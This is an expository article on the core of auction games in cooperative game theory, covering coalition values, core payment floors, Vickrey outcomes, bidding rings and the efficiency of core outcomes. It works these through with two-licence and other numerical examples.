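# The core of an auction game: which outcomes are stable for the auctioneer and the bidders

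## An auction as a game between an auctioneer and bidders

An auction game is a cooperative game whose players are the auctioneer and the bidders. Each group of players has a value, which is the most its members could gain by trading only among themselves. Economists use the game to judge auctions of several goods at once, where the winners and prices can look reasonable even though some group could do better by making its own deal. The core is the set of outcomes for which no such group exists.

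When one painting is for sale, a bidder needs to know only how much the painting is worth to it. Bidding on several goods is harder, because the value of one good can depend on which others the bidder gets. A phone company, for example, may have little use for a radio licence in one region without the licence for the neighbouring region. *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2001) describes a sale of five buildings from a bankrupt real estate firm, in which the auctioneer took bids on single buildings and on a "complex" of three. It also discusses a planned US sale of twelve spectrum licences, which a bidder could combine in 4,095 ways. A package is a set of goods that a bidder may receive, and an auction that takes bids on packages is called a package auction or combinatorial auction.

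### Packages, payments and payoffs

The auctioneer is player 0, the bidders are players 1 to $n$, and $N$ is the set of all players. Most of the literature calls the auctioneer the seller. Bidder $i$ has a valuation $v_i$, which assigns a money value to every package, with the empty package worth zero. Most versions of the model also assume that an extra good never lowers a package's value, since a bidder can throw away what it does not want. Valuations are otherwise unrestricted, so a pair of goods may be worth more or less than the two separately. Day and Milgrom (2007), in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions*, let a package include delivery dates and warranties, which matter when the auctioneer is buying rather than selling.

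Ausubel and Milgrom's draft also assumes that each bidder knows its own values and does not revise them on learning what others would pay. It further assumes that each bidder cares only about its own package and payment, not about what its competitors get. The second assumption is a simplification for spectrum auctions, where the winners go on to compete for the same customers.

An allocation assigns a package to each bidder without giving any good out twice. The auctioneer may keep some goods, or all of them. An outcome is an allocation $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ together with a payment $p_i$ from each bidder to the auctioneer. Bidder $i$'s payoff is value minus payment:

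$$\pi_i = v_i(x_i) - p_i$$

An auctioneer with no use for the goods has a payoff equal to the sum of the payments. Day and Milgrom allow for an auctioneer who does have a use for them, or who must produce them first, by adding a term $u_0(x)$:

$$\pi_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i + u_0(x)$$

The value of $u_0$ is set to zero when nothing sells, so for a manufacturer it is minus the cost of making what the bidders buy. Below, $u_0$ is always zero unless stated otherwise.

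Suppose an auctioneer has two licences, A and B, and faces three bidders. Bidder 1 values A at 7 and has no use for B. Bidder 2 values B at 6 and has no use for A. Bidder 3 values the pair at 10 and either licence alone at zero. If bidder 1 buys A for 4 and bidder 2 buys B for 3, each of them has a payoff of 3, bidder 3 has zero, and the auctioneer has 7, for a total of 13. If the two payments rise to 6 and 5, each winner's payoff drops to 1 and the auctioneer's rises to 11, but the total is still 13. If the pair goes to bidder 3 instead, the four payoffs add up to 10 at any price.

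This holds generally. When one adds up the payoffs of all the players, every payment appears twice, once with a minus sign for the bidder and once with a plus sign for the auctioneer, and only the values remain:

$$\pi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i = u_0(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(x_i)$$

So the allocation alone fixes the total value, and the payments settle who gets how much of it.

### What transferable utility assumes

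That separation depends on transferable utility, the assumption that a payment lowers the payer's utility and raises the recipient's by the same amount. Kalai (2007), in *Games in Coalitional Form*, a survey of cooperative game theory, gives two conditions that together ensure this. First, each player's utility must equal the value of what it receives plus its money, so that a bidder's willingness to pay for a licence does not depend on its wealth. Second, the players must have enough money to make the transfers, which rules out budget limits.

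The assumption treats money only as a common unit of account, so a unit of money need not bring a rich bidder and a poor one the same satisfaction. In *The Assignment Game I*, a founding paper on markets of this kind, Shapley and Shubik consider the assumption most defensible in an open marketplace, where many people buy and sell for money, often using other people's. Companies bidding for licences fit that description fairly well, at least while the sums are small next to what they can borrow. Shapley and Shubik also let any player pay any other, so one bidder could compensate another directly. They remark that when people avoid such side payments, it is usually because of custom or ethics, not a hard rule.

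Assuming transferable utility makes it much simpler to describe what a group can do. Because the members can split their total payoff however they like, that single number replaces a list of every combination of payoffs the group can reach.

### Coalitions and their values

Game theory has two branches. The strategic branch studies which moves players choose under given rules, which in an auction are their bids. The cooperative branch leaves out the moves and studies which groups could form and how their members could share the proceeds. A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function that assigns a value to every coalition, which is any group of players, from a single player to all of them.

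Kalai's first example is about water purification rather than auctions. Three towns need plants, which would cost them 20, 30 and 50 if each built its own. The first two towns could share a plant for 40 and save 10. The first and third could share one for 60 and also save 10. The second and third would save nothing, because a joint plant would cost 80, the same as two separate ones. One plant for all three would also cost 80, saving 20. These savings are the coalition values, and the towns still have to decide how to divide the 20.

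For an auction, the value of coalition $S$ is the most total value its members can create with no help from outsiders:

$$w(S) = \begin{cases} \max_{x} \displaystyle\sum_{i \in S,\ i \neq 0} v_i(x_i) & \text{if } 0 \in S \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } 0 \notin S \end{cases}$$

The maximum runs over the allocations that give goods only to bidders in $S$. (If the auctioneer has its own value or cost, the sum also includes $u_0(x)$.) It is the total value the group could get by trading without the other bidders. Nobody has to expect the group to do this, but its members can compare that value with what the actual auction offers them. The formula contains no bids, prices or auction rules, so $w$ is the same for a sealed-bid sale as for one with rising prices.

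In the two-licence example, the four players form eight coalitions that include the auctioneer:

| Auctioneer together with | Best allocation | Coalition value |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | no sale | 0 |
| bidder 1 | A to bidder 1 | 7 |
| bidder 2 | B to bidder 2 | 6 |
| bidder 3 | A and B to bidder 3 | 10 |
| bidders 1 and 2 | A to bidder 1, B to bidder 2 | 13 |
| bidders 1 and 3 | A and B to bidder 3 | 10 |
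| bidders 2 and 3 | A and B to bidder 3 | 10 |
| bidders 1, 2 and 3 | A to bidder 1, B to bidder 2 | 13 |

The rows with bidder 3 and one rival show the conflict over the licences. Giving licence A to bidder 1 would create a value of 7, but it would break up the pair that bidder 3 values at 10, so the group creates the most value by giving bidder 1 nothing. Only bidders 1 and 2 together create more value than bidder 3 does.

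Every coalition without the auctioneer is worth zero, even all three bidders together, because the bidders have money but no licences. If bidder 1 pays bidder 3, one gains exactly what the other loses. The zero value also depends on the assumption that bidders care only about their own packages. If bidder 2 lost business whenever a rival won licence A, its payoff outside the deal would depend on how the auctioneer dealt with the other bidders, and zero would be the wrong value.

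Adding a bidder $i$ to a coalition $S$ never lowers the coalition's value, because the best allocation for $S$ is still available, with $i$ receiving the empty package at value zero. The model also requires that when a bidder leaves, the others' part of the sale is still possible. This is obvious for licences, but Ausubel and Milgrom, in *Ascending Proxy Auctions*, state it as an assumption because their framework also covers cases such as a club that uses an auction to choose both its facilities and its members.

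The auctioneer therefore belongs to every coalition with a positive value. No single bidder does in the two-licence example, because the auctioneer and any two bidders can create at least 10. Branzei, Fragnelli and colleagues (2006), in *Two Classes of Cooperative Games Related to One-Object Auction Situations*, use the established term "big boss" for such an indispensable player. Being indispensable does not mean that the auctioneer takes everything, since the auctioneer alone is also worth zero.

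Branzei and colleagues also prove that in single-object auctions, among coalitions that include the auctioneer, a bidder never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. This can fail in package auctions. Bidder 1 adds nothing to the coalition of the auctioneer and bidder 3, which is still worth 10, but adds 3 once bidder 2 has joined, because it takes both small bidders to beat the large one. This is much of the reason package auctions are harder than single-object auctions.

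If the auctioneer values the goods, the coalition values change but the structure of the game does not. Suppose each licence is worth 2 to the auctioneer if it stays unsold. Day and Milgrom count no sale as zero, so each licence sold subtracts 2 from a coalition's value. The value of the auctioneer's coalition with bidder 1 falls from 7 to 5, with bidder 3 from 10 to 6, and with all the bidders from 13 to 9. Branzei and colleagues instead credit the auctioneer with the value of unsold goods. By their method, the auctioneer alone would be worth 4, and every other coalition in the table would be worth 4 more than under Day and Milgrom's. Both conventions describe the same gains from trade, but readers need to know which one a paper uses before comparing its numbers with another paper's.

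### The different game inside a bidding ring

Economists also apply cooperative game theory to bidding rings, which are groups of bidders who secretly agree not to compete with each other to hold down the price. Oishi (2010), in *Collusive Behavior of Bidders in English Auctions*, cites reports of rings in the antique, fish and timber trades. The ring game is easy to confuse with the auction game, but its only players are the bidders, and the auctioneer is the victim of their collusion.

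Branzei and colleagues work out both games for one object that three bidders value at 210, 90 and 60 and that is worth nothing to the seller. In the auction game, any coalition that includes the auctioneer and bidder 1 is worth 210. For the ring game, suppose the price rises until one bidder is left. Bidder 1, acting alone, wins when bidder 2 drops out at 90, and gains 120. If bidders 1 and 2 form a ring, the price stops at 60 and they gain 150 together. A ring of bidders 1 and 3 still gains only 120, because bidder 2 pushes the price to 90. A ring of all three gets the object for nothing and gains 210. A ring without bidder 1 gains zero, since it cannot win at a profit.

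The same three bidders are therefore worth zero in one game, where they have no auctioneer and so nothing to trade, and 210 in the other, where they take part in the auction and the auctioneer sells to them at a low price. Bidder 1 gets the object in every case above, so the ring creates no value and only takes money that the auctioneer would have received. A ring's gain also depends on the auction rules and on how the bidders outside it behave, neither of which affects $w$.

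Still, the two games are linked when there is one object, because a ring's gain equals the value of the coalition of everybody minus the value of the coalition that remains when the ring's members leave. For the ring of bidders 1 and 2, that is 210 minus the 60 that the auctioneer could create with bidder 3. The relation holds because bidder 3's value is both the price the ring has to pay and the most that the object could be worth without the ring.

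The ring game and the auction game have different cores. Oishi studies knockouts, the private re-auctions through which ring members share their gains, and proves that the resulting divisions lie in the core of the ring game, so the members have reason to stay together. The auction game also includes the auctioneer as a player. A division in the core of the ring game can therefore fall outside the core of the auction game, because the auctioneer may do better by calling off the sale and dealing with someone else.

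### Where the model came from

Markets with one seller and several buyers were among the first cases studied in cooperative game theory. Branzei and colleagues trace the single-object game to von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* of 1944. Shapley analyzed a market with many sellers in 1955, and later work built on the version in Shapley and Shubik (1971). In their assignment game, each seller owns one house and each buyer wants one. A seller who values a house at $c$ and a buyer who values it at $h$ are together worth $h - c$, or zero if that is negative. A larger coalition is worth the most total profit it can make by splitting into such pairs, so a coalition of only sellers or only buyers is worth nothing. The sale price doesn't affect a pair's value because it only moves money between the two, just as payments cancel in the auction game. But the assignment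 game can't represent a buyer like bidder 3, who wants two things or neither.

Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, studied auctions in which each bidder names a menu of offers, one for every action the auctioneer might take, and pays what they offered for the action the auctioneer picks. An action can be any division of the goods, so menus cover packages. Bernheim and Whinston showed that if the bidders know each other's values, a plausible class of equilibria always leads to an efficient action, one that maximizes total value. Ausubel and Milgrom note in their chapter on proxy auctions that this format has equilibria in the core.

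Two papers from 2002 brought these lines together. *The Package Assignment Model* (Bikhchandani and Ostroy, 2002) extended the assignment problem to buyers who trade whole packages, where the value of a package need not equal the sum of the values of its goods. *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2002), the published version of Ausubel and Milgrom's draft, described auctions in which bidders choose their own packages. It proved that when computer proxies bid for the bidders, the outcome is in the core with respect to the values the bidders report. The definition of the coalition value function has hardly changed since. *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* (Maniyar, 2026) defines it in the same way and illustrates it with two goods and three buyers, one of whom wants only the pair.

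## What it means for an outcome to be in the core

The core compares what each group of players receives in an outcome with the group's coalition value. Call the list of all payoffs, $\pi = (\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$, a utility split. A utility split is in the core if

$$\sum_{i \in N} \pi_i = w(N) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{i \in S} \pi_i \ge w(S) \ \text{ for every coalition } S \subseteq N$$

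The equation means that the payoffs add up to the most value all the players can create together. The inequalities mean that no coalition receives less than it could create by itself. An outcome is core-stable if its utility split is in the core.

If the inequality fails for some $S$, then $S$ is a blocking coalition. Its members could leave, create $w(S)$ among themselves, and give each member its old payoff plus an equal share of the shortfall:

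$$\pi_i' = \pi_i + \frac{w(S) - \sum_{j \in S} \pi_j}{|S|}$$

Everyone in $S$ is then better off. The converse also holds. If some separate deal makes every member better off, the new payoffs add up to more than the old ones but to no more than $w(S)$, so the inequality must have failed. In *Fair Payments for Efficient Allocations in Public Sector Combinatorial Auctions*, Day and Raghavan (2005) instead say that a group blocks an outcome if it can bring the seller more revenue without making any bidder in the group worse off. With transferable utility, this definition is equivalent, since the seller can give each of those bidders a little of the extra revenue.

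Coalitions without the auctioneer are worth zero, so they restrict the outcome very little. For a single bidder the constraint is $\pi_i \ge 0$, meaning that no bidder pays more than its package is worth to it. If this holds for each bidder, the constraint for any group of bidders holds too. The main restrictions come from coalitions of the auctioneer and some set of bidders. With $n$ bidders there are $2^n$ such coalitions, which is more than a million for twenty bidders.

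This simplification depends on the auctioneer owning all the goods at the start. If participants own goods, they can trade with each other, so coalitions that exclude the auctioneer can have positive value. For example, some participants were sellers in the 2016–17 US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auction, which moved spectrum from television broadcasters to mobile carriers. In *Reallocative Auctions and Core Selection*, Rostek and Yoder (2025) study auctions where bidders can both buy and sell, and show that the outcome can be outside the core even with a single good and positive revenue.

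### Core constraints as floors on payments

Auction designers mostly set payments, so it helps to write the constraints in terms of payments. Take the coalition of the auctioneer and a set $L$ of bidders. The auctioneer receives everybody's payments, and each bidder in $L$ receives its value minus its own payment. Their total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i + \sum_{i \in L} \big( v_i(x_i) - p_i \big) = \sum_{i \notin L} p_i + \sum_{i \in L} v_i(x_i)$$

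The payments made by bidders in $L$ cancel. (On the right, $i \notin L$ runs over the other bidders.) The total must be at least the coalition's value, so

$$\sum_{i \notin L} p_i \ \ge\ w(\{0\} \cup L) - \sum_{i \in L} v_i(x_i)$$

The right-hand side is the most value the bidders in $L$ could get if they had the goods to themselves, minus the value they get now. This is the value they lose because the other bidders take part. Bosshard and Seuken (2021), in *Shapley-Based Core-Selecting Payment Rules*, define the core by requiring that the bidders outside $L$ together pay at least this much. Only the winners among them pay, because a losing bidder who paid anything would have a negative payoff, and the constraint where $L$ contains every other bidder rules out paying a loser to take part.

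Goel, Khani and Paes Leme (2015), in *Core-competitive Auctions*, interpret the floors on winners' payments as offers from losing bidders to evict winners. They consider bidders who each want one fixed thing. A group of losers could offer to pay the auctioneer to replace some of the winners with them, and an outcome is in the core when no such offer exceeds what those winners pay. Their main application is an advertising space on a web page that holds either $k$ text ads or one large image. If the text ads win, each winning advertiser must pay at least the value of the best text ad left out, and all $k$ together must pay at least the value of the best image, though this group floor doesn't determine how they divide the total.

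A blocking coalition can include winning bidders. In an example from Day and Raghavan, three bidders win one item each and pay 10 apiece, while a fourth would pay 28 for the two items that bidders 1 and 2 won. The auctioneer already collects 30, so it would lose money by selling only to the fourth bidder. But if bidder 3 also keeps its item and still pays 10, the auctioneer collects 38. The coalition therefore needs bidder 3, even though bidder 3 is no better or worse off. Because the auctioneer collects bidder 3's 10 either way, bidders 1 and 2 must together pay at least 28 to prevent the block.

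Day and Raghavan take a winner's contribution to a rival deal to be its value for the new package minus its current payoff, because a winner would not join a deal that gave it less than it already has. Suppose that in the two-licence example bidder 1 pays 5.5 for licence A and bidder 2 pays 4.5 for licence B. Bidder 1 values licence A at 7, so its payoff is 1.5. Its contribution to a deal in which it keeps licence A is $7 - 1.5 = 5.5$, the same as it pays now. If the two winners' full values, which total 13, counted as a competing offer, no payments below those values would be stable.

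### The core of the two-licence example

With values of 7 for A, 6 for B and 10 for the pair, the payoffs must add up to 13, which is possible only if bidder 1 gets A and bidder 2 gets B. If a coalition $S$ must receive at least $w(S)$, the bidders outside it can receive at most $13 - w(S)$. The table lists this limit for each coalition and the equivalent minimum for payments.

| Auctioneer together with | Coalition value | Limit on the payoffs of the others | Floor on the payments of the others |
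|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | $\pi_1 + \pi_2 + \pi_3 \le 13$ | $p_1 + p_2 + p_3 \ge 0$ |
| bidder 1 | 7 | $\pi_2 + \pi_3 \le 6$ | $p_2 + p_3 \ge 0$ |
| bidder 2 | 6 | $\pi_1 + \pi_3 \le 7$ | $p_1 + p_3 \ge 0$ |
| bidder 3 | 10 | $\pi_1 + \pi_2 \le 3$ | $p_1 + p_2 \ge 10$ |
| bidders 1 and 2 | 13 | $\pi_3 \le 0$ | $p_3 \ge 0$ |
| bidders 1 and 3 | 10 | $\pi_2 \le 3$ | $p_2 \ge 3$ |
| bidders 2 and 3 | 10 | $\pi_1 \le 3$ | $p_1 \ge 4$ |

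Bidder 3 can receive neither more than zero nor less, so $\pi_3 = 0$. Of the remaining limits, only $\pi_1 + \pi_2 \le 3$ matters, because with non-negative payoffs it implies all the others. The core is therefore

$$\pi_3 = 0, \qquad \pi_1 \ge 0, \qquad \pi_2 \ge 0, \qquad \pi_1 + \pi_2 \le 3, \qquad \pi_0 = 13 - \pi_1 - \pi_2$$

With $\pi_1$ on one axis and $\pi_2$ on the other, the core is a right-angled triangle. At the corner $(0, 0)$ the winners pay their full values, 7 and 6, and the auctioneer receives 13. At $(3, 0)$ bidder 1 pays 4 and bidder 2 pays 6. At $(0, 3)$ they pay 7 and 3. On the side between those last two corners the auctioneer receives 10, and one winner can gain only if the other loses.

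Bidder 3 wins nothing, but its value determines where that side lies. Without bidder 3, the core would be a rectangle, with bidder 1 paying anything from 0 to 7 and bidder 2 anything from 0 to 6.

Fritsch, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Relationship Between Core Constraints and Core-Selecting Payment Rules*, work through an almost identical auction, with bids of 6 and 7 on single items against 9 for the pair. They point out that the floors on individual winners' payments are redundant. The same is true here, because if the two payments total at least 10 and bidder 2 pays no more than 6, bidder 1 must pay at least 4. The floor on the total and the rule that nobody pays more than its bid therefore describe the whole core. Larger auctions often need several floors. In the advertising example, either the floor on single text ads or the floor on all of them can be the binding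 one.

If bidders 1 and 2 pay 7 and 6, the auctioneer has 13 and every bidder, including the two winners, has zero. No group can improve on this outcome, because every coalition with the auctioneer already has 13 and no coalition can create more. If the winners instead pay 5.5 and 4.5, the auctioneer has 10 and each winner has 1.5. The auctioneer and bidder 3 then have 10 together, exactly what they could create, so they can't gain from a separate deal.

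The outcome with payments of 4 and 3 is not in the core. These are the payments in a Vickrey auction, which charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because it takes part. The auctioneer receives 7 and bidder 3 receives nothing, but together they could create a value of 10. If the auctioneer called off both sales and sold the pair to bidder 3 for 8.5, the auctioneer's payoff would rise from 7 to 8.5 and bidder 3's from 0 to 1.5. Any price between 7 and 10 would leave both better off.

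This deal would leave the players as a whole worse off, since bidders 1 and 2 would lose 6 between them while the auctioneer and bidder 3 would gain only 3. It would not be stable either, because the auctioneer and bidders 1 and 2 would then have 8.5 together and could create 13. A block therefore shows only that the auctioneer had a better offer available than the one it took, and does not predict where the players will end up.

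Maniyar describes a real case from the FCC's auction. After the main bidding, a further stage with Vickrey payments determined which frequency blocks each winner would get. In an area of Illinois and Wisconsin, T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular bid \$12.2 million in total for the blocks they received, and paid nothing. Dish Network had bid about \$237,000 for one of the blocks that went to U.S. Cellular. If the bids reflect the bidders' values, the government and Dish could both have gained from a sale of that block at any price below Dish's bid. Payments of only about \$237,000, less than 2% of what the winners had bid, would have been enough to rule out that deal. When competition is weak, an outcome can be in the core and still raise very little revenue.

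### What stability claims

The idea is much older than auction theory. Platt (2008), in *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core*, traces it to Edgeworth, who in 1881 described a "final settlement" that no group of traders could improve on by making new contracts among themselves. Day and Milgrom point out that after a core outcome in an auction, no group that includes the seller wants to back out in favour of another deal. They add that if some participants agree on a non-core outcome before the auction, one of them may later find a better offer and break the agreement.

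Day and Milgrom's evidence that being in the core matters comes from matching markets, such as those that assign new doctors to hospitals. A matching is stable if no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to what they got, which is the core condition applied to pairs. Field studies and laboratory experiments suggest that procedures designed to produce stable matchings stay in use much longer than those that produce unstable ones. This evidence is only suggestive for auctions. Doctor matching runs every year with many of the same hospitals, which gives them many chances to learn to bypass the system, while a country may sell a given set of licences once in twenty years.

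In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom also defend the core, this time as a standard of competition. They ask how low an auction's revenue must be before it is unacceptably low. They imagine two or more brokers who compete to hire the auctioneer and the bidders. A broker who hires a team $S$ keeps the value the team creates, $w(S)$, and pays each member $i$ a wage, $\pi_i$. In equilibrium, brokers do not lose money, so the wages of the whole group $N$ add up to at most $w(N)$. Brokers also cannot profit by hiring any team $S$, so that team's wages must add up to at least $w(S)$. These two conditions define the core, so the core consists of exactly the wages that could prevail when brokers compete.

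Treated as wages, the earlier payments of 4 and 3 give the auctioneer 7, bidders 1 and 2 each 3, and bidder 3 nothing. A rival broker could offer the auctioneer 8 and bidder 3 a wage of 1, sell the pair of licences to bidder 3 inside the team, and keep a profit of 1. With payments of 5.5 and 4.5, every possible team's total wages are at least as much as the value it can create, so no broker can make such a profit.

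This argument is why Ausubel and Milgrom call revenue below the core uncompetitive. Every point in the triangle is an equilibrium for the brokers, so the argument doesn't single out one fair price. There is only one auctioneer and only one bidder who values licence A at 7, and even intense competition between brokers doesn't determine how those two divide the value they create. The argument also requires the brokers to know everybody's values, which is a strong assumption for a real market.

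### How the core differs from Nash equilibrium and envy-freeness

A set of bids is a Nash equilibrium if no bidder can gain by changing its own bid within the auction rules while the others keep theirs. The core instead concerns deals among groups, which may include the auctioneer, even if the rules don't allow those deals. An outcome can meet either condition without meeting the other.

In a Vickrey auction, honest bidding is each bidder's best choice whatever the others do, so honest bids are a Nash equilibrium. In the two-licence example, honest bids lead to payments of 4 and 3, an outcome that the auctioneer and bidder 3 block. Bidder 3 can gain only through a deal with the auctioneer outside the auction's rules, because to win the auction it would have to bid above 13 and would then pay 13 for licences worth 10 to it.

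When winners pay their own bids, an outcome can be in the core even if the bids are not a Nash equilibrium. Suppose bidders 1, 2 and 3 bid their values of 7, 6 and 10. Bidders 1 and 2 win and pay 7 and 6, which is in the core. But bidder 1 could save 2 by bidding 5, because the two winning bids would still total 11, more than bidder 3's 10.

The word "core" can also confuse readers because some papers use it for groups of bidders who coordinate their bids. In *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023), a group blocks a set of bids if its members can gain by changing their own bids together while everyone else bids as before. Because only bidders can form such groups, low revenue is not a reason for instability, though it is the usual reason in the auction game.

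Another common standard is envy-freeness, which requires that no participant would rather have someone else's package at the price that person paid. Ausubel and Milgrom give an example with two identical items. Bidder 1 bids 12 for one item and 13 for both, and bidder 2 bids 12 for one and 20 for both. Under the Vickrey rule each wins one item, but bidder 1 pays 8 and bidder 2 pays 1, so bidder 1 envies bidder 2. The outcome is still in the core when the bids are true values, because the auctioneer and bidder 1 together get 13 and the auctioneer and bidder 2 together get 20, which is exactly what each pair could create on its own.

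An outcome can also be envy-free but outside the core. When bidders 1 and 2 pay 4 and 3 for the licences, neither wants the other's licence, and bidder 3 has no use for a single licence at any price. Bidder 3 would like both licences for 7, but no single winner holds both. Goel and colleagues describe the core as ruling out this kind of envy, which a set of losers feels towards a set of winners they could replace. They add that the core does not rule out envy between winners, and that ordinary envy-freeness makes little sense when participants can't swap places, as when an image does not fit in a text ad's slot.

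### Objections to the core as a standard

Many auctioneers are not allowed to make side deals. A government that has announced rules and a winner usually can't then sell the same licences to a losing bidder. If it can't, the result stands even though the government and Dish could both have gained from a deal. Goeree and Lien (2016) observe in *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions* that legal and political constraints of this general sort are common, though economic theory has tended to treat them as secondary.

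Defenders of the core reply that a blocked outcome is hard to justify even when nobody can act on the block. Day and Milgrom note that expert auctioneers usually run sales on behalf of someone else, and ask how such an auctioneer would explain to the owner, or to "a skeptical public", why it turned down a group offering more than the winners paid. Day and Raghavan argue that a public agency has a duty to allocate fairly, and that winners who pay too little have not shown that they deserve the goods more than their competitors. This is a reasonable answer, but it now treats the core as a standard for judging which complaints have merit rather than a forecast of which outcomes will survive.

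Core-stability is also an incomplete guide to what the public will accept. Day and Milgrom mention that "heads rolled" in New Zealand after second-price auctions of spectrum, in which the highest bid was sometimes orders of magnitude above the second-highest. Yet when one licence is for sale and bids equal values, charging the winner the second-highest bid is a core outcome, because no one else has offered the auctioneer more. New Zealanders were angry about the gap between what winners paid and what they had been willing to pay, and core-stability doesn't limit that gap.

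Another objection is that the members of a blocking group must first discover that they could block. To do that they need to know one another's values, which companies treat as trade secrets, and there may be a million groups to consider. Goeree and Lien answer that the auctioneer can find such groups after the bidding, by working out the bidders' values from their bids. This answer is stronger for auctions than for most markets, since the auctioneer belongs to every group that could block and has usually seen every bid, but dishonest or hidden bids weaken it. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that encryption makes it possible to verify an auction's result without revealing the bids. If even the auctioneer never saw them, nobody could find the better deal that a blocking group might make.

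Platt also points out that the definition of the core ignores what happens to players outside the blocking coalition, who may have a lot to lose and may be able to stop it from forming. In Platt's example, three children play catch and get payoffs of 1, 4 and 1. A child left alone gets 0. Children 1 and 3 could leave together and get 2 each, so they block the current outcome. But suppose the children take turns proposing new groups, in the order 1, 2, 3, and a group forms only if all its members propose it. If child 1 proposes to leave with child 3, child 2 can offer child 3 a game worth 3 to each of them. Child 3 would accept, leaving child 1 alone. Child 1 can foresee this and proposes nothing, so the payoffs stay at 1, 4 and 1 although they are not in the core.

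The example refuted part of a published theorem, under which only core outcomes would survive this sort of bargaining. Platt concludes that a bargaining procedure leads reliably to the core only if it limits what outsiders can do while others negotiate, or protects them from harm when a group leaves. The case is less like an auction because the children can't pay each other, but something similar could happen in the two-licence example. At starting payments of 4 and 3, bidders 1 and 2 would each lose 3 if the auctioneer dealt with bidder 3, and together they can outbid any offer bidder 3 can afford. If making an offer takes time or money, bidder 3 may not make one, and the low payments would stand.

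The auctioneer, though, gains from the contest whoever wins, so it has a reason to invite bidder 3's offer if the rules allow it. Once bidder 3 is willing to bid up to 10, bidders 1 and 2 can keep their licences only by paying at least 10 between them, and the resulting outcome is in the core.

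## Why every core outcome maximises total value

In the two-licence example, every core outcome gives licence A to bidder 1 and licence B to bidder 2, which is the allocation with the highest total value. In any auction game with transferable utility, every core outcome likewise has an efficient allocation. The definition of the core requires the payoffs to add up to $w(N)$, but this equation follows from the absence of blocking coalitions, so it is not an extra assumption. *Fast Core Pricing for Rich Advertising Auctions* (Hartline, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) leaves the equation out of its definition and derives it in one line.

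Take any outcome, with allocation $x$. Because payments cancel, the payoffs add up to the total value of the allocation, which can't exceed $w(N)$:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \pi_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(x_i) \le w(N)$$

Now suppose that no coalition blocks the outcome. All the players together are also a coalition, so they must already receive at least what they could create:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \pi_i \ge w(N)$$

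Both statements can be true only if the total value of the allocation is exactly $w(N)$, which makes the allocation efficient.

Suppose the auctioneer instead sells both licences to bidder 3 for 8. The payoffs add up to 10, which is 3 less than the players could create. If they move the licences to bidders 1 and 2 and share the missing 3 equally, each of the four gains 0.75:

| | Payoff if bidder 3 buys both for 8 | Payoff after the change |
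|---|---|---|
| Auctioneer | 8 | 8.75 |
| Bidder 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Bidder 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Bidder 3 | 2 | 2.75 |

To reach this outcome, bidder 1 pays 6.25 for licence A and bidder 2 pays 5.25 for licence B. The auctioneer gives 2.75 of this money to bidder 3 and keeps 8.75.

The auctioneer and bidders 1 and 2 receive only 8 between them, so they can also block without paying bidder 3 to give up licences, which few auctioneers would do. This works for any inefficient outcome in which no bidder has a negative payoff, because the auctioneer and the bidders who would win in an efficient allocation can create $w(N)$ on their own and currently receive less. Every bidder has to take part in blocking only if every bidder would win something in an efficient allocation. For example, suppose bidder 3 is absent and the auctioneer sells licence A to bidder 1 for 7 but keeps licence B. Neither bidder can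 offer the auctioneer a better deal alone, but all three players gain if bidder 2 buys licence B and bidder 1 gets a small discount.

### An efficient allocation can still be blocked

An outcome can maximise total value and still lie outside the core. If the two licences are allocated efficiently with payments of 4 and 3, the auctioneer and bidder 3 block the outcome. Hartline and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which bidders 1 and 2 each value one item at \$100 and bidder 3 values the pair at \$101. Selling to bidders 1 and 2 maximises total value, at \$200. But under the Vickrey rule each winner pays \$1, so the auctioneer receives \$2, while bidder 3 would pay up to \$101.

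Hartline and colleagues also compared payment rules on about 20,000 auctions for advertising space on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They gave the space to the most valuable combination of ads under every rule, so the total value was the same. Even core payments chosen to favour the bidders brought in almost 100% more revenue than Vickrey payments on average, and almost 20% more than a common industry rule that charges each advertiser the next advertiser's bid. They used the same bids for every rule, though advertisers might bid differently if the rule changed.

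### When a bidder can't pay what a good is worth to it

The efficiency proof depends on transferable utility, which budget limits violate. Suppose an auctioneer has one good, which bidder 1 values at 10 but has only 3 to spend on, and which bidder 2 values at 5 and can pay 5 for. If bidder 1 buys it for 3, the auctioneer and bidder 2 would both do better by trading at a price of 4, since the auctioneer would get 4 rather than 3 and bidder 2 would gain 1 rather than nothing. Bidder 1 would like to outbid this offer but cannot afford to, so no outcome that gives bidder 1 the good is stable.

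A sale to bidder 2 at a price from 3 to 5 is stable. Bidder 1 can't offer the auctioneer more than bidder 2 pays. All three players won't agree to move the good to bidder 1 either, because the auctioneer and bidder 2 already share a value of 5 and the good is worth only 3 to bidder 1. At a price below 3, bidder 1 could outbid bidder 2. So every core outcome sells the good to bidder 2, for a total value of 5.

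Payments still cancel in this example and the group of all players may still block, but a group that could create more value can no longer always make every member better off. Moving the good to bidder 1 would create 5 more, but bidder 1 would get that gain from using the good and couldn't turn it into money for the others. A single number $w(S)$ therefore no longer describes what a group can do. The auctioneer and bidder 1 can create 10 together, but the auctioneer's share can't exceed 3.

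Bichler and Waldherr (2022) note in *Core Pricing in Combinatorial Exchanges with Financially Constrained Buyers* that core outcomes are still weakly Pareto efficient, which means that no other possible outcome is better for every player. If a better outcome existed, all the players would join to block the original one.

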